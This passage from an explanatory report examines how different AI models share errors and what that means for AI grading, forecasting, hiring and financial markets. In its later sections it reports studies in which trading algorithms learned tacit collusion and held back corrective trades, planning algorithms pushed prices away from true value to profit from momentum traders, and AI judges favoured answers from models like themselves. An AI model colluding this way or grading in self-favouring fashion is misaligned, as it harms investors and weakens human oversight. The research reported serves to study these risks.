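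Agreeing more often than random choice would predict is weak evidence that models are alike, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. Students taking the same exam would probably agree more often than chance too. Comparing which models agree most is more informative. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, as an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5 points more agreement. On Hugging Face, however, the company and the underlying architecture mattered more than accuracy. Some unrelated models almost always made the same errors. For example, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

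Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly across the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. By chance, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. They pick the same wrong answer on a third of that 9%, so chance agreement is 49% plus 3%, or 52%. If the models actually agree on 76% of questions, they exceed chance by 24 points out of a possible 48, and CAPA is 0.5. Unrelated models score 0, and models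 that always give the same answer score 1.

Observed agreement takes account of how confident the models are. For each question, it is calculated by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. If one model gives "yes" a 51% chance and "no" 49%, and the other does the reverse, their observed agreement is about half, whereas comparing only their top answers would show complete disagreement.

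Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA, which measures how similar models' errors are after adjusting for their accuracy, was higher in the more accurate groups. This is evidence against the view that competition produces variety, because customers choose mostly among the most accurate models, whose errors were the most alike.

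### AI judges and AI recruiters

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Mistakes that other models shared with the judge counted as correct, which overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. The judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken.

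Using a judge from another company doesn't fully solve this. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, the largest judge from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Meta model's, although the Meta model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

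Adding more judges may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a cheaper and faster grading model, against panels of large language models. On 82 of the 83 questions where Jev was confident and wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers, and the larger models tended to improve more when the two models in a pair had differed more at the start.

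Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been unsuitable.

In a second simulation, each firm filled one job, and the researchers compared the hires with their own ratings of the applicants. Among firms using AI, those that all relied on a single model hired worst, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory suggests. Firms that each used one of the companies' newest models hired best. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but in this case their accuracy mattered more than variety.

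### Three companies' forecasts

Answering exam questions is quite different from advising investors and lenders. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested forecasting instead, using 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were settled between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability that the answer would be yes. A model's error on a question was its estimate minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

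The errors of any two of the three models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. The average was 0.78 after dropping 154 questions whose answers the models probably knew from training. At that level, three models count as about 1.2 independent judges. All three also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and a correlation would not reveal this part of the shared bias.

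The 0.77 correlation exaggerates how alike the models' faults are, because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. If two people each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, both are 50 points too low if it lands heads and 50 points too high if it lands tails. Their errors correlate perfectly, although neither has misjudged anything. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from older research on other questions.

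Spiro's second study looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had picked up the models' errors. It covered 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and compared the forecasters' combined estimate shortly before the launch with their estimate about three months later:

change in estimate = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier estimate) + β₂ × (models' estimate − earlier estimate)

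β₁ accounts for people learning about the outcome, and β₂ measures any further pull towards the models. Spiro estimated β₂ at 0.023, which means forecasters moved about 2% of the way towards the models' view. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the effect could easily be zero.

That is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and their combined estimates were much more accurate than any of the three models' estimates. In early 2023, they could only have consulted a chatbot older than the models Spiro tested.

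The third study compared average errors across five topics. On questions settled before ChatGPT's launch, the forecasters' errors closely resembled the models', with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, for example, both overestimated the chance of yes by 25 points. Spiro concludes that the models learned these biases from what people had written. On questions settled after the launch, the correlation was −0.28, but there were only 60 of them, and chance could easily explain the change. The 0.87 is also weak evidence of shared bias, because it compares only five topics and because a run of surprising outcomes would push the errors of people and models in the same direction.

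If Spiro is right about where the biases came from, people who have never used a chatbot may still share its biases. An independent judgement would then help only if it drew on evidence other than the books and news the models learned from.

### What makes models alike

Spiro suggests that overlapping training text, similar preference training and similar architecture could all play a part, but doesn't test them. Begin and colleagues tested preference training, which trains a model towards answers that human raters, users or a learned scorer prefer. They used published models that exist in versions from before and after this step. They had each version answer the same questions several times and measured how strongly the errors of the different runs correlated:

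| Model | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 variant from Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The Princeton result is the least reliable, because that model did little better than guessing before preference training, and guesses don't correlate. The rise probably occurs because preference training makes a model concentrate on the kind of answer that raters favor, so it gives the same answer more often when asked again.

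These are correlations between runs of one model. They help explain why a thousand users of a chatbot get the same mistake, but they don't show that preference training makes rival companies' models more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) came closer to testing that in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They trained three different open models with a method related to preference training, and the average correlation between the errors of six judges built on them fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The training was brief, and the direction of the change depended on which models they included, so it is still unclear whether preference training makes rival models more alike.

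Begin and colleagues also built a small prediction market. Ten copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B each started with $100 and bet on which of two answers to a question was true. An automatic market maker set the price of answer 1 at

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of shares sold in each answer and b controls how fast the price moves. Buying an answer therefore raises its price, and a copy bought only if its confidence exceeded the current price. The market favored the right answer 67.6% of the time, while a single copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Markets with anywhere from 5 to 40 copies did about equally well.

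Mixing models made more difference. Across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM, the average correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different ones. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. (A later section discusses such mixtures as a remedy.)

Most of these models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all the questions came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA. Many people get its questions wrong because of popular misconceptions. Models trained on the same myths may agree more on these questions than on others.

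### Shared faults or just hard questions?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that nobody can say whether models agree too much without first deciding how often independent models would agree. (Two of them had helped to build the case they were questioning: Nikhil Garg worked on Kim and colleagues' study, and Raghavan on the 2021 theorem about monoculture.)

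In a hypothetical yes-or-no test, half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each have a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 30% chance of getting a hard one right, so each is right 60% of the time overall. Among questions of the same difficulty, their errors are independent. If their errors were also independent across the whole test, they would be both right or both wrong on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the questions. Instead, this happens on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. The mix of easy and hard questions alone gives their errors a correlation of 0.375.

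Jo and colleagues therefore estimated each question's difficulty along with each model's ability, using a method from educational testing:

probability that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. With this adjustment, most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On Hugging Face some excess remained, and the models clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at.

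The method infers a question's difficulty from the models' answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of the same misconception looks hard, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed independent, and the similarity appeared only after they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. The Helm result could therefore mean that its models are independent, or that they are too alike for the sample to show it.

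Kohli used people's answers to measure how hard each question was. 100 people had answered each question, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and a question counted as hard if they disagreed. On three sets of questions, nine models from seven families counted as only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while the same calculation for people gave 4.0 to 5.8. On the main set, the models' majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent votes would have been, and difficulty explained only about 7% of that gap. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never all be wrong.

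The distinction between difficulty and shared faults matters less than it seems if the hope is that models will correct one another. In the example, each model gets only 30% of the hard questions right, so a majority vote of a hundred such models would almost always be wrong on them. When capable models do worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, the question probably contains something that misleads them all, which is very close to a shared bias.

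Faulty answer keys are another possible explanation, and they could make better models look more alike than they are. Suppose the key to a yes-or-no test is wrong on 3% of questions. Two models that are really 95% accurate, with unrelated errors, will both be marked wrong on nearly all of those questions, and their errors will appear correlated at 0.33. For two models that are 65% accurate, also with unrelated errors, the same key produces a correlation of only 0.01. So the finding that accurate models share more errors may partly reflect mistakes in the answer keys. Forecasting questions largely avoid this problem, because the answers come from actual events.

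### Measurements on newer models

Recent models from different companies still share many of their errors. In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers then added three of Google's Gemini models. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models, so using different companies' models did not make the errors more independent. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, judged by how weaker open models did, the correlations on this test barely changed. That is evidence against Jo and colleagues' explanation, but a faulty answer key could still account for some of the overlap.

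Correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of problems, about two and a half times the share that the pairwise correlations implied, though that 5.2% is only 17 problems. No rival has the right answer to these problems, but the models may still give different wrong answers, which would warn a user who compared them.

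The closest evidence on share forecasts, which are numbers, is *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. Models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than models from different families.

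By the first section's formula, the measured correlations between different models imply these ceilings on the effective number of independent judges:

| Study | Task | Correlation (r) | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Rough numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.8 |
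| Chen | Mixed exam questions | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Begin and colleagues | Popular misconceptions | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Kohli | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.6 |

These tasks are too different for the table to show whether models are converging over time. But a second model still adds something, and how much depends on the model. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, combined models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026). GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 made similar predictions, while those of xAI's Grok 4 differed more. Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but excluding it from the best team of five forecasts lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered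 the score by less than 0.1.

Rival models can disagree a good deal on less clear-cut tasks. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared how different companies' models scored the same texts on qualities such as evasiveness. Newer models from OpenAI and Google agreed more than their predecessors, but in one comparison their scores still correlated at only 0.61.

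## Whether arbitrage works when traders use similar models

Arbitrage seems to need fewer independent people than any other correction, because one trader who knows better can move a price if that trader has enough money. The amount needed depends on how many others share the mistake.

Suppose a share is worth 100 and a popular AI model values it at 110. Traders who follow the model hold a fraction s of the capital in the market, and everyone else values the share correctly. If both groups trade equally hard on the gap between the price and their own valuation, the price settles at the average valuation, weighted by capital:

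price = 110s + 100(1 − s) = 100 + 10s

The dissenters can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. They earn 10s per share if the price returns to 100. As Friedman's argument implies, the reward for dissent grows with the mistake. But the dissenters' capital, 1 − s, shrinks at the same time. They can make up for this by borrowing. If each dissenter trades with L times its own capital, the price becomes

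100 + 10s / (s + L(1 − s))

Bringing it down to 101 then takes L = 9s/(1 − s):

| Capital that follows the model (s) | Price without borrowing | Dissenters' gain per share | L needed to reach 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 105 | 5 | 9 |
| 75% | 107.5 | 7.5 | 27 |
| 90% | 109 | 9 | 81 |

No sensible lender would let a short seller trade with 81 times its capital. The dissenters could also grow by reinvesting their profits, but that is slow. Selling at 109 and buying back at 100 earns 8.3%, so they would need nine such trades in a row to double their money. Meanwhile, the model's followers work against them by buying whenever the price dips to 105, because the model values the share at 110.

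Nobody has measured s. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which 62% of 938 American investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. But the survey counted people rather than the capital they control, and a few large funds with their own analysts could outweigh many people using chatbots. For most large companies, s is probably still low, but it could be much higher for small companies that few professionals follow.

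### Why traders who are right can still lose money

The table assumes that the price returns to 100 before anything happens to the dissenters. Three economic theories explain why it may not.

De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann (1990) showed in "Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets" that mistaken traders create risk because nobody can predict how mistaken they will be tomorrow. In their model, two assets that pay the same safe dividend can trade at different prices. Rational traders have short horizons and may have to close their positions when the price gap is even wider, so they bet too little to eliminate it.

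A shared model could make this risk worse, because one update can change the opinions of a thousand traders on the same day. With s at 0.9, a new version that valued the share at 120 instead of 110 would push the price from 109 to 118. Anyone who had sold short at 109 would be down 9 per share, as much as they had hoped to make.

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in "The Limits of Arbitrage", added that the people who spot mispricing mostly trade with other people's money. Clients who can't evaluate a fund manager's reasoning judge the manager by results. If the mispricing grows, the fund loses money and clients withdraw, so the manager has to sell just when the opportunity is best.

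Suppose the shared mistake is now pessimism, and a share worth 100 sells for 90. A fund with 100 of its clients' money borrows another 200 and buys 300 worth, which is 3.33 shares. Then the price falls to 75. The holding is worth 250 and the debt is still 200, so half the clients' money is gone. The fund now holds five times its equity instead of three, and its lenders will probably insist that it return to three. What the clients end up with depends on what the fund has to sell at 75:

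| After the price falls to 75 | Shares kept | Debt left | Clients' money once the price reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund holds on | 3.33 | 200 | 133 |
| It sells enough to return to three times equity | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Clients also withdraw half of what is left | 1 | 50 | 75, including the 25 they withdrew |

The fund is right about the share in all three cases. In the third, its clients still lose a quarter of their money, and the forced sales push the price further from 100.

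The third case becomes more likely if many people use similar models. A client who wonders whether the manager has made a mistake can ask a chatbot, and the fund's lenders may use a similar model to value the shares they hold as security. Both will get the pessimistic answer, which could make them doubt any manager who bets against the models' shared bias, though this is speculation about how clients and lenders would behave.

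The third theory is about waiting. In "Bubbles and Crashes" (2003), Abreu and Brunnermeier assumed that no single trader can bring an inflated price down, and that traders discover the problem at different times without knowing how many others already have. Each may then prefer to own the overpriced share for a while. Say the price is 109 and will rise by 2 next month unless it collapses to 100. If p is the chance of a collapse, holding the share pays as long as

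2(1 − p) > 9p

which is true for any p below about 18%. Everybody can know that the price is wrong while nobody sells.

Similar AI models might help arbitrage. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, prices are corrected late because traders learn of the mispricing at different times. If many traders' AI models flagged the same overpriced share on the same morning, the traders might all sell at once and correct the price quickly, though the correction could look like a crash. This only works for mistakes that the AI models can detect.

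In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Markus Brunnermeier (2026) applies the theory to AI traders. He argues that people have to understand a price move before they will bet against it. When AI systems buy for reasons that nobody can reconstruct, a human trader can't tell whether they have made a mistake or found new information, so the safe choice is not to trade. Brunnermeier presents this as a bad scenario worth preparing for, and thinks the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

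### The quant funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by statistical methods lost unusually large sums, although the stock market as a whole was fairly calm. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo investigated the losses in "What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?" They couldn't see the funds' holdings, so they built a simple, similar strategy that bought shares that had just done badly and sold short those that had just done well.

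Their strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday and gained 5.92% on Friday. Funds like these typically borrowed heavily. With eight dollars of positions for every dollar of capital, the three-day loss would have been about 25%. A fund that kept its positions through Friday would have ended down about 7%, and one that halved them on Thursday night would have ended down about 16%.

Khandani and Lo argue that one or more large funds had to sell in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. Their trades moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio. Those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further. The funds held similar portfolios because they had applied similar methods to similar data, not because they had agreed to. Many of them made money by correcting small mispricings.

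Prices took only days to recover. The funds' problem was that they held the same positions, so prices could recover as soon as the forced selling stopped, without anyone having to discover that a widely used model was wrong about what companies were worth. If traders share an AI model's bias, the price could stay wrong after the selling stops, because the people who might trade to correct it would still get the same valuation.

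### AI traders in simulated markets

Andrew Lo also worked on the study that tests AI traders most directly. Ross and colleagues split each order that a language model placed into two parts:

order = λ × (true value − price) + the rest

The first part pushes the price towards the true value, and λ measures how strongly. The variance formula in the first section implies that adding traders removes "the rest" only if it is uncorrelated across models.

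To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per scenario and compared "the rest" for all 21 pairs of models. "The rest" was more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models, whether capability was measured by a general knowledge test or by users' votes in chatbot comparisons. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging any number of such models could reduce the variance of "the rest" only from 0.021 to 0.010, about the same reduction as averaging two independent traders.

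This evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because each model appears in six of them. "The rest" also isn't all error. Two good human analysts would both react to a gloomy report, so their orders would be correlated. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such reactions can be well reasoned. More capable models may therefore behave similarly partly because they respond sensibly to the same facts.

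Next they built a market for a single share. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. The traders were copies of one language model, which received a noisy estimate of the true value, and "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. Each round the price moved by

δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

where a larger δ means a thinner market, in which the same orders move the price more. The researchers measured tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value, and ran each market five times.

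Tracking error fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders. With only language models trading, the error was about 1.3 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded the most cautiously, so it left the largest errors. As optimists would predict, AI traders are good at arbitrage when the information is right, and their agreement does no harm.

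The researchers then tested the effect of misleading information by having each language model also read eight pieces of market commentary in every round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, the models still tracked the true value better than noise traders did. In the misleading version, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of fair value was 25–30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower figure. With only language models trading, tracking error rose to five to seven times that of a market of noise traders. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction under the mixed commentary, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so under the misleading commentary.

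In the terms of the toy price, this is a large shared error with s equal to 1, and the result leaves little doubt about how bad that would be. It is much less informative about whether arbitrage would stop a real market from getting there:

- The market had no informed dissenters. The only other traders bought and sold at random, so nobody could profit by betting against the mistake.
- The commentary told the models what to do. The experiment may have measured how readily they follow instructions more than how they misjudge value.
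- Every market contained a single model, so the study didn't test whether a mixture would have done better.
- There was one share, its true value didn't depend on trading, and the misinformation test had only three runs per condition.

Other experiments suggest that identical traders don't always price badly. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a classic laboratory market in which human traders regularly produce bubbles. The asset was always worth 14, which traders could calculate. Markets made up of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o stayed within about 1 of that value, while 20 copies of GPT-3.5 typically missed by about 5. The average human market price missed by about 21. Of three markets that mixed six models, two stayed close to 14 and the third had a bubble. The typical miss in the mixed markets was about 2.4, which was worse than in markets with only the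 best model but better than in markets with only the worst. These are old models, and the traders had all the information they needed, unlike investors who ask ChatGPT about Chinese companies.

The results are less encouraging when each trader knows something the others don't, which is the situation Hayek thought markets handled so well. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, gave 11 buyers and 11 sellers private limits on what they could pay or accept. If the market worked perfectly, they would make six trades per round at $2. In a human experiment from 1962, prices were typically within 3.5% of that level by the fifth round. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini were within 11.7%, the full GPT-5.4 within 15.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro within 28.1%. GPT-5.4 often improved its offers by one cent at a time and never closed the deal. So even when different copies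 of a model hold different information, it may not reach the price. (In the small prediction market that Begin and colleagues built, ten copies of one model were no more accurate together than one alone.)

### Different models with the same selling rule

In a larger simulation of AI agents that manage people's savings, Kohli found that having investors use different models rather than similar ones made almost no difference to market-wide falls.

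The simulation uses the actual daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. AI agents control 5% of the market. Each agent gets its opinions about individual shares from one of several providers, and many also follow automatic safety rules. Half sell when prices become more volatile, and 30% cut their holdings by 50% once an account has lost 15%. Clients talk to their agents more often after large price moves, which leads to more trading.

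Kohli first calculated how many independent investors these agents are worth. Let H be the sum of the providers' squared market shares, ρ the part of a model's opinion that all providers share, and h the part that depends on the individual client. For a very large number of clients, the effective number is

1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, which gives an H of 0.66. With ρ at 0.48 and h at 0.4, the formula gives 2.0. Splitting the market among countless tiny providers would raise the result only to 3.5, because ρ would stay the same. Kohli took the value of ρ from Ross and colleagues, so this result does not independently confirm their estimate.

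The main outcome is the size of the worst 1% of five-day market falls that the agents cause. Kohli compared several remedies:

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | +0.2% (±5) |
| Spreading each agent's trades over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Giving clients different risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| Capping the agents' total trading when it surges | −35% (±4) |
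| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

Using different providers doesn't help because opinions about shares mostly move money from one company to another. The whole market falls only if the agents sell nearly everything at the same time, and the safety rules make them do this. The same agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large when they checked risk daily and traded immediately as when they reviewed each client monthly on staggered dates.

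Provider concentration mattered much more when Kohli introduced an error. A five-day burst of false pessimism in the dominant provider's model lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it hit one of ten equal providers. But when the same error hit every provider, the market fell 1.22% with one dominant provider and 1.28% with ten equal ones. Diversity among providers therefore protects against one company's mistake but not against a mistake they all share. Kohli also recommends diversity to reduce crowding into individual shares, but in the simulation it reduced that crowding by at most about 5%.

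These results depend on how the simulation works. The agents follow formulas instead of running on language models. They make only small adjustments around a fixed long-term portfolio, which partly explains why their opinions don't move the whole market. More importantly for arbitrage, nobody in the simulation looks for mispriced shares. Other investors appear only as a pool of buyers and sellers that gradually absorbs the agents' orders. Kohli accepts that real arbitrageurs could soften the falls by trading against the agents, or make them worse by selling first.

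Arbitrageurs would need enough money to offset the trades of agents that share a model, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives an idea of the scale of those trades. When 400 agents ran on one model, a single false headline crashed the simulated market in nearly every setting. Crashing deeper markets took more agents. For comparison, 1,500 agents would be about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, although those accounts don't all trade one share on one model's advice.

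### Informed traders who don't correct the price

The dissenting traders discussed so far want to correct the price but lack the means. Dissenters may also find it more profitable to leave the price wrong.

Suppose the price is 110, the share is worth 100, and each share that informed traders sell short lowers the price by 1. If they sell q shares in total, their profit is q(10 − q). Many competing traders would keep selling until the price reached 100 and the profit was gone. A cartel would stop at five shares, earn 25, and leave the price at 105, with half the mispricing uncorrected.

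Human traders find it hard to collude without talking to each other. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which the informed traders were reinforcement-learning algorithms, programs that try out different trades and repeat the profitable ones. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to hold back from trading on what they knew, and earned more than they would have under competition.

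Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes two ways trading algorithms learn to hold back. When there is little random trading, they learn that an aggressive order moves the price past a threshold, after which the others trade aggressively too and everybody earns less. When there is a lot of random trading, they give up on aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Both make prices less informative. With a moderate amount of random trading, the algorithms compete. The second mechanism is itself a shared bias, because all the algorithms that could correct prices learn to be too timid.

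*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) studies a market with a few informed traders, some arbitrageurs with limited money, and momentum traders, who buy whatever has been rising. The informed traders are algorithms that can plan ahead. When momentum trading is strong, they respond to good news by pushing the price above the true value together, waiting for the momentum traders to follow, and selling to them. They do this without communicating.

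Here the traders who know the true value make money by moving the price away from it, which is a problem for Friedman's argument that destabilizing speculation loses money. Friedman could reply that speculators as a group may still lose, because the momentum traders' losses pay for the others' gains, but that wouldn't make the price more accurate. People who take advice from chatbots may be the momentum traders this strategy needs. Kohli cites research from 2024 in which language models' forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did.

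Goldstein considers these experiments credible because, unlike human volunteers, the algorithms can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. But the simulated market is still much simpler than a real one. For example, it has only a few informed traders, and a newcomer might break up the cartel. The results also may not apply to language models. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement-learning algorithms with language models. The reinforcement-learning algorithms coordinated closely and were prone to runs, in which investors all pull out at once. The language models were less prone to runs but harder to predict.

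*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) has a more favorable theoretical result for arbitrage. In its model, AI traders have no information of their own and learn only from prices, while human traders have private information. The AI traders end up with the same trading rule, however differently they start out. As more of them use it, competition among them drives profit per trader to zero. The most sophisticated humans, who combine private information with what prices reveal, always earn more than the AI traders. Even humans who ignore what prices reveal earn more than the AI traders if there is enough random trading, because prices are then too noisy for them to learn much from.

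So the crowd's profits shrink and the dissenter's don't, at least in theory. But the AI traders in this model end up interpreting prices correctly, so they have no shared bias to exploit. The humans also get their information free and never face a client who wants the money back. (Whether anyone would pay for such information is the problem that Grossman and Stiglitz raised, which the next section takes up.)

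### Regulators' warnings and evidence from real markets

Financial authorities have worried about similar trading models for several years. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI traders might take "increasingly correlated positions" because so many of them rely on a few models or data sets. According to elmerdata's blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture*, which quotes the warning, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, called in June 2026 for supervisors to improve their ability to see herding and possible collusion by algorithms. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's committee, fears a monoculture in which nobody has a financial incentive to use a different model, according to Advisor Perspectives' *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That's Terrifying* (2026). In that case, the dissenters in the toy example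 would choose to switch to the common model before they ran out of money.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, think AI could make markets either more or less stable, although shared data and faster trading would make a crisis quicker and more severe. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a paper from the Federal Reserve System, reports experiments in which AI agents showed little of the human tendency to follow the crowd, and concludes that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding. This is an advantage, but traders who ignore the crowd can still make the same mistake as everyone else. If a thousand people each privately ask the same chatbot, they may all buy the same overpriced stock without following one another.

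Evidence from trading is thin and mixed. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines posts written with AI on two investment forums. On Seeking Alpha, which publishes fairly serious analysis, the opinions in these posts predicted later returns, and AI use was associated with better-informed trading by small investors. On WallStreetBets, a rowdier forum on Reddit, AI-assisted posts were more emotional and preceded higher trading volume and volatility. AI use there followed surges in buying, so it may have been as much a result of the excitement as a cause. Overall, AI use was associated with better prices among one group of investors and possibly worse prices among the other.

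Sabkha and Jbir (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*, found that wider use of AI was associated with less stress in the financial system on ordinary days, but could amplify collective moves once markets were already under strain. This fits Ross and colleagues' simulation, where agreement helped until the shared information was wrong. However, a correlation with AI adoption can't establish that similar models were the cause.

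In the most detailed record of AI agents trading real accounts, large losses seem to come more from the agents' settings than from their opinions. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months and 6,400 closed positions, of which 205 were liquidated, meaning that losses forced them to close. Those 205 accounted for 74% of the gross losses. Of these, 128 came from agents that combined a momentum strategy with a trading-frequency slider set to 5, though that combination made up only about 11% of the positions. Momentum agents with a lower frequency had no liquidations in 411 positions. This resembles Kohli's finding that shared rules can do more damage than shared opinions. Typical positions were also five times the money behind them, so a 20% price move against the agent was enough to wipe out the stake, even if the agent later turned out to be right.

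Some professionals see this as an opportunity. Alsahli (2026) suggests that herding by small investors who use AI could create mispricing for active fund managers to exploit (*AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, on the blog of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts). If enough managers try, s will stay low for the shares they cover.

Researchers should be able to test this directly. They could list the shares that popular models overrate, as Cao and colleagues did for companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen, then check whether those shares become more expensive as more people use the models and how long their prices take to come back down.

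## Whether it still pays to form an independent judgement

The dissenting traders in the previous section knew what the share was worth without doing any research. Real investors have to read accounts, call suppliers or visit factories, while a chatbot's valuation costs almost nothing. If that low price leads investors to stop researching, a shared bias will last longer because fewer people will have the evidence to correct it.

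### Why some mispricing has to remain

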